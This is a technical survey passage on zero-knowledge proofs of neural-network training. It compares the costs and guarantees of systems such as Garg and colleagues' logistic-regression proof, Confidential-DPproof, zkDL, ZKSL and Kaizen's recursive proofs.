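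Frontier models train on batches of millions of tokens, so the tables of weights should matter little. They matter more in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel blocks, called experts. If a layer has 64 experts and sends each token to two of them, each expert processes on average 1/32 of the batch, and *B* in the formula is that smaller number of tokens.

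A better proof system does not need to commit to every table. The GKR protocol, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, applies sumcheck layer by layer, from the output back to the input. The prover then commits only to the initial inputs and final outputs, as Shahabi explains in *GKR for LLM Inference Proving*. In the worked layer, *Y*, d*X* and d*W* are plain matrix products, so a GKR-style proof does not need commitments to them. It reduces a claim about *Y* to claims about *X* and *W*, a claim about d*X* to claims about d*Y* and *W*, and a claim about d*W* to claims about *X* and d*Y*.

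Whether the prover must commit to *X* and d*Y*, which come from neighbouring layers, depends on how it handles the activation between them. Lookups and roundings interrupt the chain of sumchecks because the prover has to supply their results itself. In Sun and colleagues' system, the prover commits to the bits of the values that enter ReLU in the forward and backward passes. The verifier can use these bits to check claims about the activation's inputs, its outputs and the gradients of both, so none of those four tables needs its own commitment. The prover does commit to d*W*, which lets it prove the weight update separately from the backward pass.

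The prover must still bind the new *W*, *m* and *v*, which have 3,145,728 entries in total. No sumcheck can remove them because they are the output of one step and the input of the next. Handling intermediate values efficiently therefore widens the relative gap between inference and training. It can nearly eliminate the tables *X* and *Y* from a proof of inference, apart from the data for lookups and rounding, but a training step still has three full tables of state.

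For 4,096 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B, Sable commits to about 83 billion field elements besides the weights. If a training step doubled that number and added new weights and two averages at 34 billion each, the total would be about 268 billion, or 3.2 times the inference figure. This rough estimate doesn't account for the higher precision that training needs.

### From one step to a whole run

For a run of *T* steps, the prover's cost is

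*C*<sub>run</sub> = *T* × *C*<sub>step</sub> + *C*<sub>link</sub>,

where *C*<sub>link</sub> is the cost of showing that the steps follow one another. The cost of a step has a part that grows with the number of tokens *B*, for the matrix products and activations, and a part that grows with the number of weights *N*, for the optimizer and the new commitments. If *a* is the cost per token and *b* the cost per weight, then

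*C*<sub>run</sub> = *TB* × *a* + *TN* × *b* + *C*<sub>link</sub>.

The product *TB* is the total amount of training data, which the trainer usually fixes in advance. Larger batches then mean fewer steps and a smaller second term. For the worked layer and a billion tokens, batches of 64 require about 70 trillion committed entries, and batches of 4,096 require about 5 trillion. Trainers can't increase the batch size freely, though, because beyond a certain point the model learns less from each token.

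The simplest way to link the steps is for the verifier to check that each proof starts from the commitments with which the previous one ended. This adds almost no work for the prover, but the verifier has to read *T* proofs. The trainer also has to show that every batch came from the committed dataset in the declared order. In the protocol of Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, a public source of random bits determines the order, so the trainer can't choose it. Soundness errors also add up over a run. If each step has an error of one in 2<sup>103</sup>, the figure for Sable, a million steps together have an error of up to about one in 2<sup>83</sup>.

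With recursive proofs, the verifier no longer has to handle the long list. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, which carries a single short proof from step to step. *SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) does the same for recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every position of a sequence, so the gradient d*W* is the sum of contributions from all positions. Its prover takes 70.1 seconds per step to prove the forward pass, backward pass and update of a network with 12 million parameters. The final proof is 165 kilobytes long and takes 20 milliseconds to check, regardless of the number of steps. In exchange, the prover does extra work at each step, which is part of *C*<sub>link</sub>.

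Training steps must run in order because each needs the weights from the one before. But once the trainer has a record of the weights, optimizer state and data at every step, different machines can prove different steps at the same time, and the proofs of different layers can also run in parallel. Sun and colleagues point out that the steps and layers can be proved independently because of the commitments to the old weights, new weights and gradients. Their method can also combine matching operations from many steps into one proof.

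Saving every training state takes a lot of storage. Under Adam, a model with one billion weights has three numbers to save per weight, which at four bytes each takes 12 gigabytes per step, or 1.2 petabytes over 100,000 steps. A trainer could instead save every hundredth state, which takes 12 terabytes, and rerun the steps in between when a prover needs them. Fixed-point arithmetic helps because a rerun reproduces every integer exactly.

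Proving steps in parallel takes less time but doesn't reduce the total computation. If one step takes an hour to prove, a run of 100,000 steps uses 100,000 machine-hours, which is more than eleven years on one machine or about four days on 1,000 machines, plus the time for linking.

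## Complete runs of small models: logistic regression and private training on CIFAR-10

For models with a few thousand weights, researchers have proved complete training runs, not just single steps. In 2023, Garg, Goel and colleagues defined what such a proof must guarantee and built one for logistic regression (*Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*). This model multiplies each feature of a record by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability, for example that a borrower will repay a loan.

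### What a proof of training must guarantee

The definition treats training as a public algorithm that takes data and random numbers and returns a model. The prover commits to the data and the random numbers at the start and to the model at the end. It then proves that the algorithm, run on the committed inputs, gives the committed model. The prover has to commit to the random numbers because they determine things like the order of the records. If it could change them, it could try many orders and keep the model it liked best. The verifier can also choose the random numbers.

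Garg and colleagues require completeness, soundness and zero knowledge, the three usual properties of a proof system. Soundness here means that, once the data and random numbers are fixed, a prover has only a negligible chance of passing with any model other than the one the training algorithm produces. For efficiency, they also require that, if training takes time *T*, the proof's size grows more slowly than *T*, the prover's work grows no faster than *T* log *T*, and the verifier's work grows no faster than *T*. These requirements limit only growth rates, so a prover that takes thousands of times as long as the trainer can still meet them.

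The verifier has to know the algorithm, including the batch size, learning rate and number of steps. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that such proofs can't protect a training procedure that is a trade secret. The proofs also don't show that the training data is sound. Farooqi and colleagues note that a prover can make a valid proof for a model it trained on poisoned records.

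### Simulated parties and succinct proofs

Garg and colleagues combined two kinds of proof. The first, MPC-in-the-head, is based on secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute a result together without any of them seeing the whole input. Each party holds a share of every number, and a few shares reveal nothing about the number itself. In MPC-in-the-head, the prover plays all the parties. It commits to a transcript of what each party held, sent and received, and the verifier picks a random subset of the transcripts to open. If the prover cheats, some transcripts will contradict each other or break the rules, and the verifier will almost certainly open some of these. The system simulates 512 parties, which by the paper's formula gives a cheating prover about a one in 2<sup>64</sup> chance of escaping detection in this part of the proof.

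This method makes rounding cheap. Take the earlier example of dividing 59,840 by 256, which gives 233.75. The parties hold shares of 59,840 and of a random mask, say 1,280,100, which leaves a remainder of 100 when divided by 256. They reveal only the sum of the two, 1,339,940, whose remainder is 36. Each party then uses its own shares to compute

(59,840 + 100 − 36) / 256 = 234.

With a different mask the result can be 233. The method rounds 233.75 up for three quarters of the masks, so the masks affect the trained model and belong among the committed random numbers. A mask also has to be far larger than the number it hides, so the system needs a 128-bit field.

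The drawback of a plain MPC-in-the-head proof is that it is as large as the computation. Succinct proofs are short, but Garg and colleagues estimate that making one takes at least a thousand times as long as training, and most provers must hold a record of the entire computation in memory. An earlier system, Ligero++, ran out of its 64 gigabytes of memory on a linear model with 2,000 records.

The combined system uses the simulated parties for rounding and the activation function. Each party also computes long sums of products on its shares of the data, and the system checks these with succinct proofs built from sumcheck and hash-based commitments. The prover therefore doesn't have to send the data shares, and the proof grows much more slowly than the number of features per record. With batches of 1,024 records, increasing the number of features from 128 to 1,024 makes the main part of the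 proof 23% larger, from 623 to 765 kilobytes per step.

### One pass over 262,144 records

In the main experiment, Garg and colleagues trained on 262,144 (2<sup>18</sup>) records with 1,024 features each, about 4 gigabytes of data. With batches of 1,024 records, one pass through the data takes 256 steps. They divided the work into three phases and ran the last two on a single processor thread.

| Phase | Prover | Verifier | Proof size |
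|---|---|---|---|
| Offline: preparing the random masks | not run | not run | under 140 MB (estimate) |
| Data checks: showing that the shares match the committed data | 3,690 s | 2.5 s | 5.3 MB |
| Online: the training itself | 518 s | 24 s | 196 MB |

The two measured phases, which exclude the offline phase, take the prover about 70 minutes. That is about 4,200 times as long as ordinary training, which takes about one second, and 366 times as long as training in the 128-bit field without a proof, which takes about 11.5 seconds. Nearly 90% of the prover's time goes into the data checks, which don't depend on the model. A second model trained on the same data could reuse those checks and would add only the offline and online work.

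*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) gives a much lower prover's time for this experiment, 72 seconds. It also gives a proof size of 350 megabytes and a batch size of 2,014, which is presumably a misprint for 1,024. The proof size matches the original paper's upper limit for all three phases, but the online phase alone took seven times as long as the quoted 72 seconds. The 2024 paper compares the experiment with its own method, in which a trusted auditor repeats the training. That method took 7 seconds for the same task, making it about ten times as fast as the quoted time but about 600 times as fast as the two measured phases, although the hardware differed.

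### Private training on CIFAR-10

A proof of a whole run can also establish a property that nobody can confirm by testing the finished model. Differential privacy limits how much a model can reveal about any one training example. A training algorithm *A* is (ε, δ)-private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one example and any set *S* of possible outcomes,

Pr[*A*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> Pr[*A*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ.

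With ε = 0.55, replacing one training example can raise the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most 1.73, plus the tiny δ. The usual algorithm, DP-SGD, achieves this by computing a separate gradient for every example at each training step, shrinking any gradient longer than a limit *C*, and adding random noise to the sum before updating the weights.

An auditor who attacks the finished model can show that it leaks at least a certain amount, but can't rule out a better attack. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) proves that, if digital signatures exist, any private training algorithm has a counterpart whose models look the same to every tester but reveal the dataset to someone who knows a secret key. The auditor therefore has to check the training.

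*Confidential-DPproof* (Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues, 2024) presents a proof for DP-SGD and applies it to CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. It reports a model with 91% test accuracy and a certified ε of 0.55 (δ = 10<sup>−5</sup>) after about 100 hours of proving.

The proof covers only the last layer. A network with fixed weights, pretrained on unlabeled public images, turned each photograph into 4,096 features. DP-SGD then trained a logistic regression on those features in 225 steps of 1,024 images each. With ten classes, the regression has about 41,000 weights. Shamsabadi and colleagues chose this design because they thought a proof for a complex network would take too many resources in most settings.

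The component timings account for the 100 hours. Proving the gradient and clipping for one image takes 1.46 seconds, or about 25 minutes for a batch. The noise adds less than five seconds per step, and the weight update adds a fraction of a second. Over 225 steps, this comes to 94 hours, or about 190 on the slowest of the three processors tested. The 100 hours are probably a calculation rather than the timing of one continuous proof, because the paper describes the running time as computed from the number of steps, and the accuracy comes from a separate, ordinary training program. Shorter runs also give usable models, with 80% accuracy after 4 hours and 88% after 25.

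Nearly all the time is spent processing the images one by one. A linear model doesn't require this in principle, because the length of an example's gradient is the size of its error times the length of its feature vector. A prover could scale down the errors first and then handle the whole batch in a single matrix product, so 100 hours is not a lower limit for this task.

Before training, the prover announces the privacy level, commits to the data, and agrees with the auditor on the loss function, batch size, learning rate, clipping limit, noise level and number of steps. The two then generate the random seed together. The prover commits to a random value *k*, the auditor replies with a random value *r*, and the seed is their bitwise XOR, *k* ⊕ *r*. This prevents the prover from picking a seed that gives weak noise and keeps the seed secret from the auditor, who could use it to help extract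 private data.

The proof doesn't fully establish the privacy claim, for two reasons. First, the implementation shuffles the images and splits them into batches, while the formula for ε assumes that each image is chosen for a batch independently at random. Shamsabadi and colleagues say that the correct sampling would add little overhead. Second, the proof starts from the committed data, so it doesn't rule out earlier manipulation, such as copying information from one example into another.

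### Shorter proofs and decision trees in 2026

Only the auditor who takes part in the CIFAR-10 proof can verify it, and the proof grows with every training step. *VeriDP* (Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a recursive proof that anyone can check. This proof stays at 3 to 4 kilobytes and takes 2 to 5 milliseconds to check, however long the training lasts. Proving time still grows in proportion to the number of examples.

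Without an auditor to supply *r*, the prover must derive it by hashing its commitment to *k* together with details of the training step. A prover could therefore try many values of *k* in private, train with each, and prove only the run it prefers. Abdolmaleki and colleagues argue that their commitments prevent this, but they also recommend publishing the commitment before training starts or adding randomness from a public source. Without either measure, the guarantee seems weaker than in the interactive version.

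*ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) measured proofs of complete training runs for XGBoost, a widely used method for tables of data that builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. Proving time depends much more on the number of trees than on the number of records. On one thread and a fast local network, proving the training of 100 trees took 19 minutes for a medical dataset of 569 records, 22 minutes for 30,000 credit records, and 53 minutes for a larger dataset on forest cover.

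The prover works from the finished trees rather than repeating the search that built them. It runs every record through the trees, adds up the gradients at each branch, and shows that no other split would have scored better. Melissaris and colleagues prove that a model passes this check only if XGBoost would have produced it. The shortcut works because a finished XGBoost model keeps the result of every training step as a separate tree, whereas a neural network overwrites the same weights at each step.

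Here, too, a fast prover requires a large proof. The prover and verifier exchange 52 to 154 gigabytes, far more than the data itself, and the proof convinces only the verifier who takes part. Some of the work goes into checks that earlier systems lacked. Melissaris and colleagues found that a prover could exploit numbers wrapping around in the finite field to reverse a comparison, which would let a worse split pass as the best one.

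### Why a single layer avoids most of the cost

One step of logistic regression on a batch of *B* records is

*w* ← *w* − (*a*/*B*) *X*<sup>T</sup> (*f*(*Xw*) − *y*),

where *X* holds the records, *y* the correct answers and *a* is the learning rate. Garg and colleagues replace the usual curve *f* with a straight line, *x* + ½, cut off at 0 and 1. Two comparisons per record are enough to prove it, with no lookup table.

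Logistic regression avoids most of the extra work in a deep network's training step. It has no earlier layer to pass a gradient to, so each step needs two matrix products instead of three. The input *X* is training data that the prover has already committed to, so there is no earlier layer's output to prove. Plain gradient descent keeps no running averages, so each step passes only *w* to the next. *w* has 1,024 numbers, while the batch has more than a million. For the layer of 1,024 by 1,024 weights in the previous section, a step with Adam passes on more than three million numbers.

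Garg and colleagues see no fundamental barrier to using their method for neural networks with similarly simple activations, but they leave the necessary optimisations to future work. Proof size would be one obstacle. Each feature in the regression has one weight update to round, and their measurements imply that each feature adds about 0.16 kilobytes to the proof of a step. With 1,024 tokens, the larger layer has about 3.1 million values to round, so at the same rate it would add about 500 megabytes to the proof of a step, compared with 0.77 megabytes for a step of the regression.

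Logistic regression also has a convex loss, so there are no separate valleys where training could get stuck. A verifier could therefore check that the finished model is close to the lowest point of the loss, which makes the path training took less important, although convexity doesn't reduce the work of proving each step. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, by Tan, Gascón and colleagues, builds on this idea. The loss of a deep network has no such single lowest point to check against.

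Garg and colleagues' regression run contains about 1.1 billion arithmetic operations. The single forward pass that zkLLM proves for a 13-billion-parameter model contains about 50,000 times as many. The CIFAR-10 accuracy is also weak evidence about deep networks, because most of it comes from the fixed feature extractor, which could have billions of weights without making the proof any longer. The result is therefore a realistic guide to the work needed to prove the retraining of a finished model's last layer, but not the training of the layers below it. Provers that cover every layer, such as zkDL and Kaizen, have handled networks of about 10 million parameters.

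## zkDL: batching the proof across layers and steps

Once the trainer has a record of the run, the prover no longer has to follow the order of the steps. zkDL, which Sun and colleagues released in 2023 and published in a journal a year later, uses this to prove the same operation across many layers and steps together. For a network with 10 million weights, this cut the proving time from 49 seconds per step to 0.84.

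### One sign bit for both passes

The main obstacle to such batching is the activation function, which interrupts the chain of sums and products. zkDL supports ReLU and, as mentioned earlier, uses the same sign bit in both passes. For each input *Z*, the prover supplies two extra values: the magnitude *M* and the sign bit *S*, which is 1 for a positive input and 0 for a negative one. Three equations then connect these to the output *A* and the gradients d*Z* and d*A*:

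*Z* = (2*S* − 1)*M*,  *A* = *SM*,  d*Z* = *S* d*A*.

If *Z* = 7 and d*A* = 3, then *M* = 7, *S* = 1, *A* = 7 and d*Z* = 3. If *Z* = −5, then *M* = 5 and *S* = 0, so *A* and d*Z* are both 0. The verifier picks a random number *r* and checks all three equations at once:

(*Z* − (2*S* − 1)*M*) + *r*(*A* − *SM*) + *r*²(d*Z* − *S* d*A*) = 0.

If a prover lets the gradient of 3 through even though *Z* = −5, the first two brackets are still zero, but the third is 3. The left side is then 3*r*², which is zero only if *r* = 0.

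A prover could still cheat by setting *S* = 1 and *M* = −5. All three equations would hold with *A* = −5 and d*Z* = 3, but both results would be wrong. The prover must therefore also show that *M* isn't negative, by writing it in binary. A number *b* is 0 or 1 exactly when *b*(*b* − 1) = 0, so the verifier can use this equation to check every digit. In a finite field, −5 equals *p* − 5, which is far too large to write in the few dozen binary digits that zkDL allows.

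Proving these digits took the most work in earlier methods. In the first version of their paper, Sun and colleagues found that the digits took up over 90% of the proving time with a general-purpose sumcheck proof, because the work grows with the square of the number of activation values. zkDL merges all the digit checks into a single sum of products, and its work grows only in proportion to the number of values. For a network with two layers of width 64 and a batch of 64, proving one training step took 0.13 seconds with zkDL and 210 seconds with the general method. According to the project page, *Zero-knowledge Deep Learning*, the lookup argument in zkLLM has since superseded this way of handling ReLU.

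### Folding many products into one

The prover commits to *M* and *S* at every activation, which splits the network into separate pieces. The verifier can then check the matrix products from any layer or step against committed values. This leaves the prover with many similar claims to prove, each about the product of two tables.

A simple example of folding uses two claims about single numbers instead of tables. Suppose one training step contains the product 2 × 3 = 6 and the next contains 4 × 5 = 20. A prover that falsely claimed 7 and 19 would pass a check that the results add up to 26, so the verifier instead picks a random number *w*, multiplies the earlier result by 1 − *w* and the later one by *w*, and adds the two. With *w* = 3, the honest results give −2 × 6 + 3 × 20 = 48, and the false ones give −2 × 7 + 3 × 19 = 43.

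The prover then merges the factors too, using straight lines as in the sumcheck example earlier. The left-hand factors, 2 and 4, lie on the line 2 + 2*V*, the right-hand factors, 3 and 5, on 3 + 2*V*, and the coefficients, −2 and 3, on −2 + 5*V*. In each case *V* = 0 gives the earlier step and *V* = 1 the later one. The prover sends the polynomial

(−2 + 5*V*)(2 + 2*V*)(3 + 2*V*).

The polynomial's values at 0 and 1 are −12 and 60, which add up to 48 as required. The verifier picks another random number, say 2, where the polynomial equals 8 × 6 × 7 = 336. The verifier can compute the 8 itself, so it only has left to check that 6 × 7 = 42. The 6 is a linear combination of 2 and 4, and the 7 is the same combination of 3 and 5. The prover opens the commitments to show that both are correct.

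The prover blends tables entry by entry, which turns two matrix products into one of the same size. Each round halves the number of products. Eight equal layers over 16 steps have 128 forward products, which seven rounds reduce to one.

The random numbers protect the verifier only if the prover has already fixed its results. A prover that knew in advance that *w* would be 3 could claim 9 and 22, because −2 × 9 + 3 × 22 is also 48. In zkDL, the trainer therefore completes a group of steps and the prover commits to all the tables from those steps before the verifier sends its random numbers. The prover would have to wait for the earlier steps anyway, because the factors for a later step include the weights that those steps produce.

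### Under a second per step

Sun and colleagues tested zkDL on CIFAR-10 photographs with a fully connected network, in which every unit of a layer receives every output of the layer before. It had eight hidden layers of 1,024 units and about 10.5 million weights. The prover ran on one A100 graphics processor. With batches of 64 images, the costs per training step were as follows:

| Steps in a group | Proving time | Commitments | Rest of proof | Verification time |
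|---|---|---|---|---|
| No folding at all | 49 s | 750 kB | 85 kB | 46 s |
| 1 (layers folded) | 6.2 s | 270 kB | 12 kB | 6.3 s |
| 4 | 1.9 s | 120 kB | 3.4 kB | 1.9 s |
| 16 | 0.84 s | 61 kB | 0.88 kB | 0.84 s |
| 64 | 0.85 s | 30 kB | 0.34 kB | 0.56 s |
| 256 | 0.84 s | 15 kB | 0.091 kB | 0.33 s |
| 1,024 | 0.86 s | 8.7 kB | 0.033 kB | 0.19 s |

Proving time stops falling at 16 steps. Folding saves time because a graphics processor handles one large operation much faster than many small ones in sequence. In theory, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't reduce the prover's work. The saving ends when the data no longer fits in the processor's memory. A prover for a network with much wider layers would presumably gain less, because each of its operations would already keep the processor busy.

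Batch size hardly affects the time per step, which is 0.84 seconds with 64 images and 0.83 seconds with 16. The likely reason is the imbalance described earlier for small batches. The network has 10.5 million weights and as many gradients to commit to at every step, but 64 images produce only about half a million activation values. Larger batches would therefore reduce the time per image.

At 0.84 seconds per step, one pass through the 50,000 training images takes 11 minutes to prove, compared with nearly 11 hours without folding. Without a proof, a step on 64 images needs about 4 billion operations, which an A100 can do in a fraction of a millisecond. Even if delays between operations stretched that to a full millisecond, proving the step would take more than 800 times as long as running it.

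### Three published speeds

The published speeds for zkDL come from different set-ups. The first version of the paper reports a proving time of less than a minute per training step for a 16-layer network with more than 200 million weights and a batch size of 128. Sun and colleagues measured this on a server with two 32-core CPUs and no GPU. That version proved the layers of a step together but proved each step separately.

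The first version's timings also seem to cover less of the work. Its protocol starts from existing commitments to the weights and gradients, so the measured time probably excludes creating them. The results for two-layer networks support this. With the same number of activation values, increasing the number of weights from 2.1 million to 33 million raised the proving time only from 2.8 to 3.9 seconds. In the later version, the proving time appears to depend almost entirely on the number of weights. The figure for 200 million weights therefore doesn't show that the later prover could handle a network of that size at a similar speed.

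The project page, *Zero-knowledge Deep Learning*, gives one minute per update for a network of 10 million weights, without specifying the hardware, batch size or number of steps in a group. The closest match is the later version without folding, which took 45 to 49 seconds depending on the batch size. The sub-second speed requires groups of at least 16 steps.

### What zkDL leaves out

Sun and colleagues do not specify the weight update, leaving it to "the selected optimizer". Their security theorems assume that ReLU is the only operation in training not made up of additions and multiplications. Apart from rounding, the update in plain gradient descent fits this assumption, but Adam's does not because it uses a square root and division.

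The tested network is also much simpler than a language model, with no attention, softmax or normalisation. Folding works only for operations of the same kind and similar size. Convolutions, for instance, need a different sumcheck from ordinary matrix products, and a prover that folds one large layer with several small ones wastes work padding the small ones with zeros. This restriction should matter less for language models, which usually stack dozens of blocks of the same shape.

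To cover an entire training run with one proof, the trainer would have to keep the weights from every step. At four bytes per weight, this network's weights take up 42 megabytes per step, or 43 gigabytes for 1,024 steps, not counting gradients and activations. The prover may need far more space, because it works in a field of about 256 bits, where a number can take 32 bytes. At that size, the weights from 64 steps alone would fill 21 gigabytes, so it isn't surprising that the prover ran short of memory.

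Within a group, the total size of the commitments grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so a group four times as large needs about half as much commitment data per step. But memory and storage limit the size of a group, so a longer run needs more groups, and the total proof size and verification time grow in proportion to the length of the run. In groups of 1,024 steps, a million steps of this small network would require 8.7 gigabytes of commitments and about 53 hours of verification. A recursive proof such as Kaizen's avoids this growth.

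Verification is slow for a proof of this kind. Sun and colleagues explain that the verifier's calculations mostly have to run one after another, which graphics processors handle poorly. As with Sable, anyone allowed to see the data could repeat the computation in less time than it takes to verify the proof, even at 0.19 seconds per step.

zkDL keeps the data and weights secret only if the verifier follows the protocol. Deriving the random numbers by hashing, as described in the section on inference, would remove this condition.

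The first version also shows how to link the batches to the committed dataset. An image usually appears in a different batch on each pass through the data, so the prover commits to every image separately before training. The verifier can then combine these commitments into one for each batch. Sun and colleagues use the same commitments to let copyright owners ask whether the training set contains their work. Confirming that an image is absent takes about 0.05 milliseconds, but the search compares hashes, so it would miss a copy with a single altered pixel.

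### Proving while training continues

With zkDL, nobody can detect a false step until its whole group is finished, which is a problem when organisations that don't trust each other train a model together. For example, a bank and an insurer may hold different facts about the same customers. Each runs the model's first layers on its own data and sends the output to a third party, which knows the correct answers, runs the remaining layers and sends gradients back. A party could save effort by sending old outputs, or plant a flaw by sending invented gradients. *ZKSL* (Zheng, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system that makes every party prove its share of each step.

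ZKSL gives each layer its own proof. The party runs its layers in order, commits to the input, weights and output of each, and then proves all the layers in parallel on separate processor threads. The verifier checks that the commitment to each layer's output matches the commitment to the next layer's input. Because ZKSL doesn't fold layers together, the layers can differ in type and size.

The new weights need a new commitment at every step, and Zheng and colleagues' ZKSL reduces the work this takes. It builds on PLONK, a general-purpose proof system that lays out a computation as a table with one row for each constraint. A common way to tie weights to a commitment is to calculate their hash inside this table, which adds many rows for every weight. ZKSL instead puts the weights in a separate column. PLONK already commits to its columns, so this column's commitment also serves as the commitment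 to the weights. PLONK's existing checks for copied values then ensure that the calculation uses the same weights. Zheng and colleagues argue that the overhead is negligible, but they don't time this change separately.

They compared ZKSL with Kaizen on small image networks, using one 32-core processor:

| Network | Weights | Kaizen | ZKSL, layers in parallel | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, batch of 2 | 61,500 | 123.9 s | 11.9 s | 90% |
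| LeNet, batch of 8 | 61,500 | 183.7 s | 49.1 s | 73% |
| AlexNet | 0.5 million | 213.2 s | 98.1 s | 54% |
| VGG11 | 1.4 million | 386.5 s | 213.7 s | 45% |

The paper's largest reported reduction, 73%, is for LeNet with a batch of eight images. The advantage shrinks as batches or networks grow. Zheng and colleagues attribute the weaker results on AlexNet and VGG11 mainly to the limited number of processor cores. Kaizen's time also includes producing a recursive proof of the whole run, which ZKSL does not produce.

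The fourth model, DeepFM, predicts loan defaults. Nearly all of its 400,000 weights are in tables that hold a short list of numbers for each possible entry in a customer's record. To prove that a party read the right row, ZKSL uses random coefficients to combine the numbers in each row into one. For a batch of 64 and a table of 20,000 rows with nine numbers each, the proof took 2.6 seconds, compared with 38.9 seconds for a proof by matrix multiplication. The model reached 99.4% accuracy, compared with 98.9% for the same model in ordinary floating-point training, so fixed-point arithmetic did not visibly reduce accuracy here.

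Training can run ahead of the proofs by a fixed number of rounds, *K*. A party commits to its output and sends it on immediately while other processor threads make the proof. Before each new round, the parties exchange the proofs for the last *K* rounds. If a proof fails, they undo and repeat up to *K* rounds. A larger *K* means less waiting but more work to discard when someone cheats.

For LeNet on graphics processors, a round took 2.75 seconds when each party waited for the other's proof, 1.39 seconds with *K* = 1, and 1.27 seconds with *K* = 2. Most of the saving comes from the two parties making their proofs at the same time, since the proofs take about 2.4 seconds per round in total. Increasing *K* further would probably help little, because the provers still have to complete one round's proofs for every round of training. The training calculations take only 0.033 seconds, so even with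 *K* = 2 a round lasts nearly 40 times as long as it would without proofs. Zheng and colleagues expect that using more processors for the proofs would shorten each round.

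## Kaizen: one short proof for any number of steps

Kaizen, which Abbaszadeh, Pappas, Papadopoulos and Katz present in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, gives the verifier a single proof for a whole training run. For a network with 10 million weights, the proof is about 1.6 megabytes and takes 130 milliseconds to check, whether it covers one step or a million. The prover needs about 15 minutes per step, roughly a thousand times as long as zkDL needs for a network of similar size.

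Kaizen covers plain mini-batch gradient descent, not Adam. After each step, the prover has a commitment to the current weights and a proof covering every step so far. The trainer can therefore stop when the model is good enough, without fixing the number of steps in advance, or release an intermediate version with its own proof.

### Proving a single step

At each step, the prover first proves that step alone. It starts from commitments to the training data and the current weights, computes the forward pass, the gradients and the update, and commits to the new weights. Then it runs a GKR-style chain of sumchecks through the whole step. The sumchecks handle both linear and non-linear operations using existing methods with some further optimisations, according to the survey *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023, since updated to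 include Kaizen).

The test network is convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights across an image and computes a sum of products at every position. Sumcheck therefore still applies, but each weight takes part in many multiplications per image, whereas each weight in zkDL's fully connected network takes part in only one per forward pass.

The prover then opens the commitments to prove the claims left by the sumchecks. If it stopped there, the verifier would have to check a million proofs for a million-step run.

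### A proof that checks the proof before it

Write *c<sub>t</sub>* for the commitment to the weights after step *t*, and π<sub>*t*</sub> for the proof that the prover holds at that point. The proof π<sub>*t*</sub> shows two things together:

- one step of gradient descent, on a batch from the committed data, turns the weights in *c*<sub>*t*−1</sub> into the weights in *c<sub>t</sub>*;
- the prover has a proof π<sub>*t*−1</sub> that the verifier would accept for *c*<sub>*t*−1</sub>.

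At the first step there is no earlier proof, so the prover shows instead that *c*<sub>0</sub> holds the declared starting weights.

In a run of three steps, the verifier needs to see only π<sub>3</sub>. If the verifier accepts it, then step 3 was correct and the prover had a valid π<sub>2</sub>. A valid π<sub>2</sub> means that step 2 was correct and the prover had a valid π<sub>1</sub>, which covers step 1 and the starting weights. A trainer who swapped the weights after step 1 couldn't make π<sub>2</sub>, because they would have no valid proof for the swapped weights.

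Cryptographers call this incrementally verifiable computation, or IVC. Abdolmaleki and colleagues, who use it in VeriDP for private training, write the computation as

*z*<sub>*k*+1</sub> = *F*(*z<sub>k</sub>*, ω<sub>*k*</sub>),

where *z* is the state that passes from step to step and ω is the private input to one step. In Kaizen, *F* is a step of gradient descent, *z* is the model and ω is the batch. Every proof covers the same amount of computation, namely one application of *F* and one run of the verifier, so the proofs don't grow.

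With recursion, the next proof must cover the whole check of the previous proof, so the prover can't rely on a live verifier to send random challenges. The prover instead derives the challenges by hashing, and the next proof must also show that the prover computed the hashes correctly.

### What the extra check costs

A verifier's calculation that takes milliseconds on an ordinary processor is much slower to prove, because the prover has to express each operation in field arithmetic. The sumcheck rounds take little work to prove, since the verifier only evaluates a short polynomial in each, but hashes take more. One call to SHA-256, a standard hash function, takes more than 20,000 constraints, though cryptographers have designed other hash functions that need only a few hundred.

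Checking the openings of commitments can be the largest part of verifying a proof. With hash-based commitments, the verifier recomputes many paths through a Merkle tree. Some elliptic-curve commitments instead require a pairing, an operation on curve points that takes a very large number of constraints to express. A prover that had to include all these checks at every step could spend more time on the previous proof than on the training.

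Abbaszadeh and colleagues reduce this cost with what they call aggregatable polynomial commitments. The prover merges the new opening with those left over from earlier steps and postpones the actual check. A pair of very small polynomials shows the principle. Suppose the prover has carried over *f*(*X*) = 3 + 4*X* with the claim *f*(2) = 11, and the new step adds *g*(*X*) = 5 + *X* with the claim *g*(2) = 7. A random number, say 3, combines them:

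*h*(*X*) = *f*(*X*) + 3*g*(*X*) = 18 + 7*X*,  *h*(2) = 11 + 3 × 7 = 32.

The prover drops *f* and *g* and carries *h* to the next step with the claim *h*(2) = 32. If it had falsely claimed *g*(2) = 8, it would have to prove *h*(2) = 35, and the final opening would expose the error. As in zkDL's folding, the random number has to come after both claims.

With additive elliptic-curve commitments, the verifier can compute the commitment to *h* from the other two. A scheme based on Merkle trees needs an extra check that *h* is the combination. If the claims are about different points, a short sumcheck must first reduce them to the same point. In each case, the recursive proof covers a merge instead of a full opening, and a single opening remains after the last step.

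*Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026) describes the resulting overhead as linear for the prover and logarithmic for the verifier, whatever the number of steps. These growth rates don't give times in seconds, but the comparison with ZKSL in the previous section allows a rough estimate. There, Kaizen took 123.9 seconds for a step of LeNet with two images and 183.7 seconds with eight. If the time grows linearly with the number of images, each image adds 10 seconds to a fixed time of about 104 seconds. LeNet has only 61,500 weights, so committing to them can take little of that fixed time, and most of it is probably recursion.

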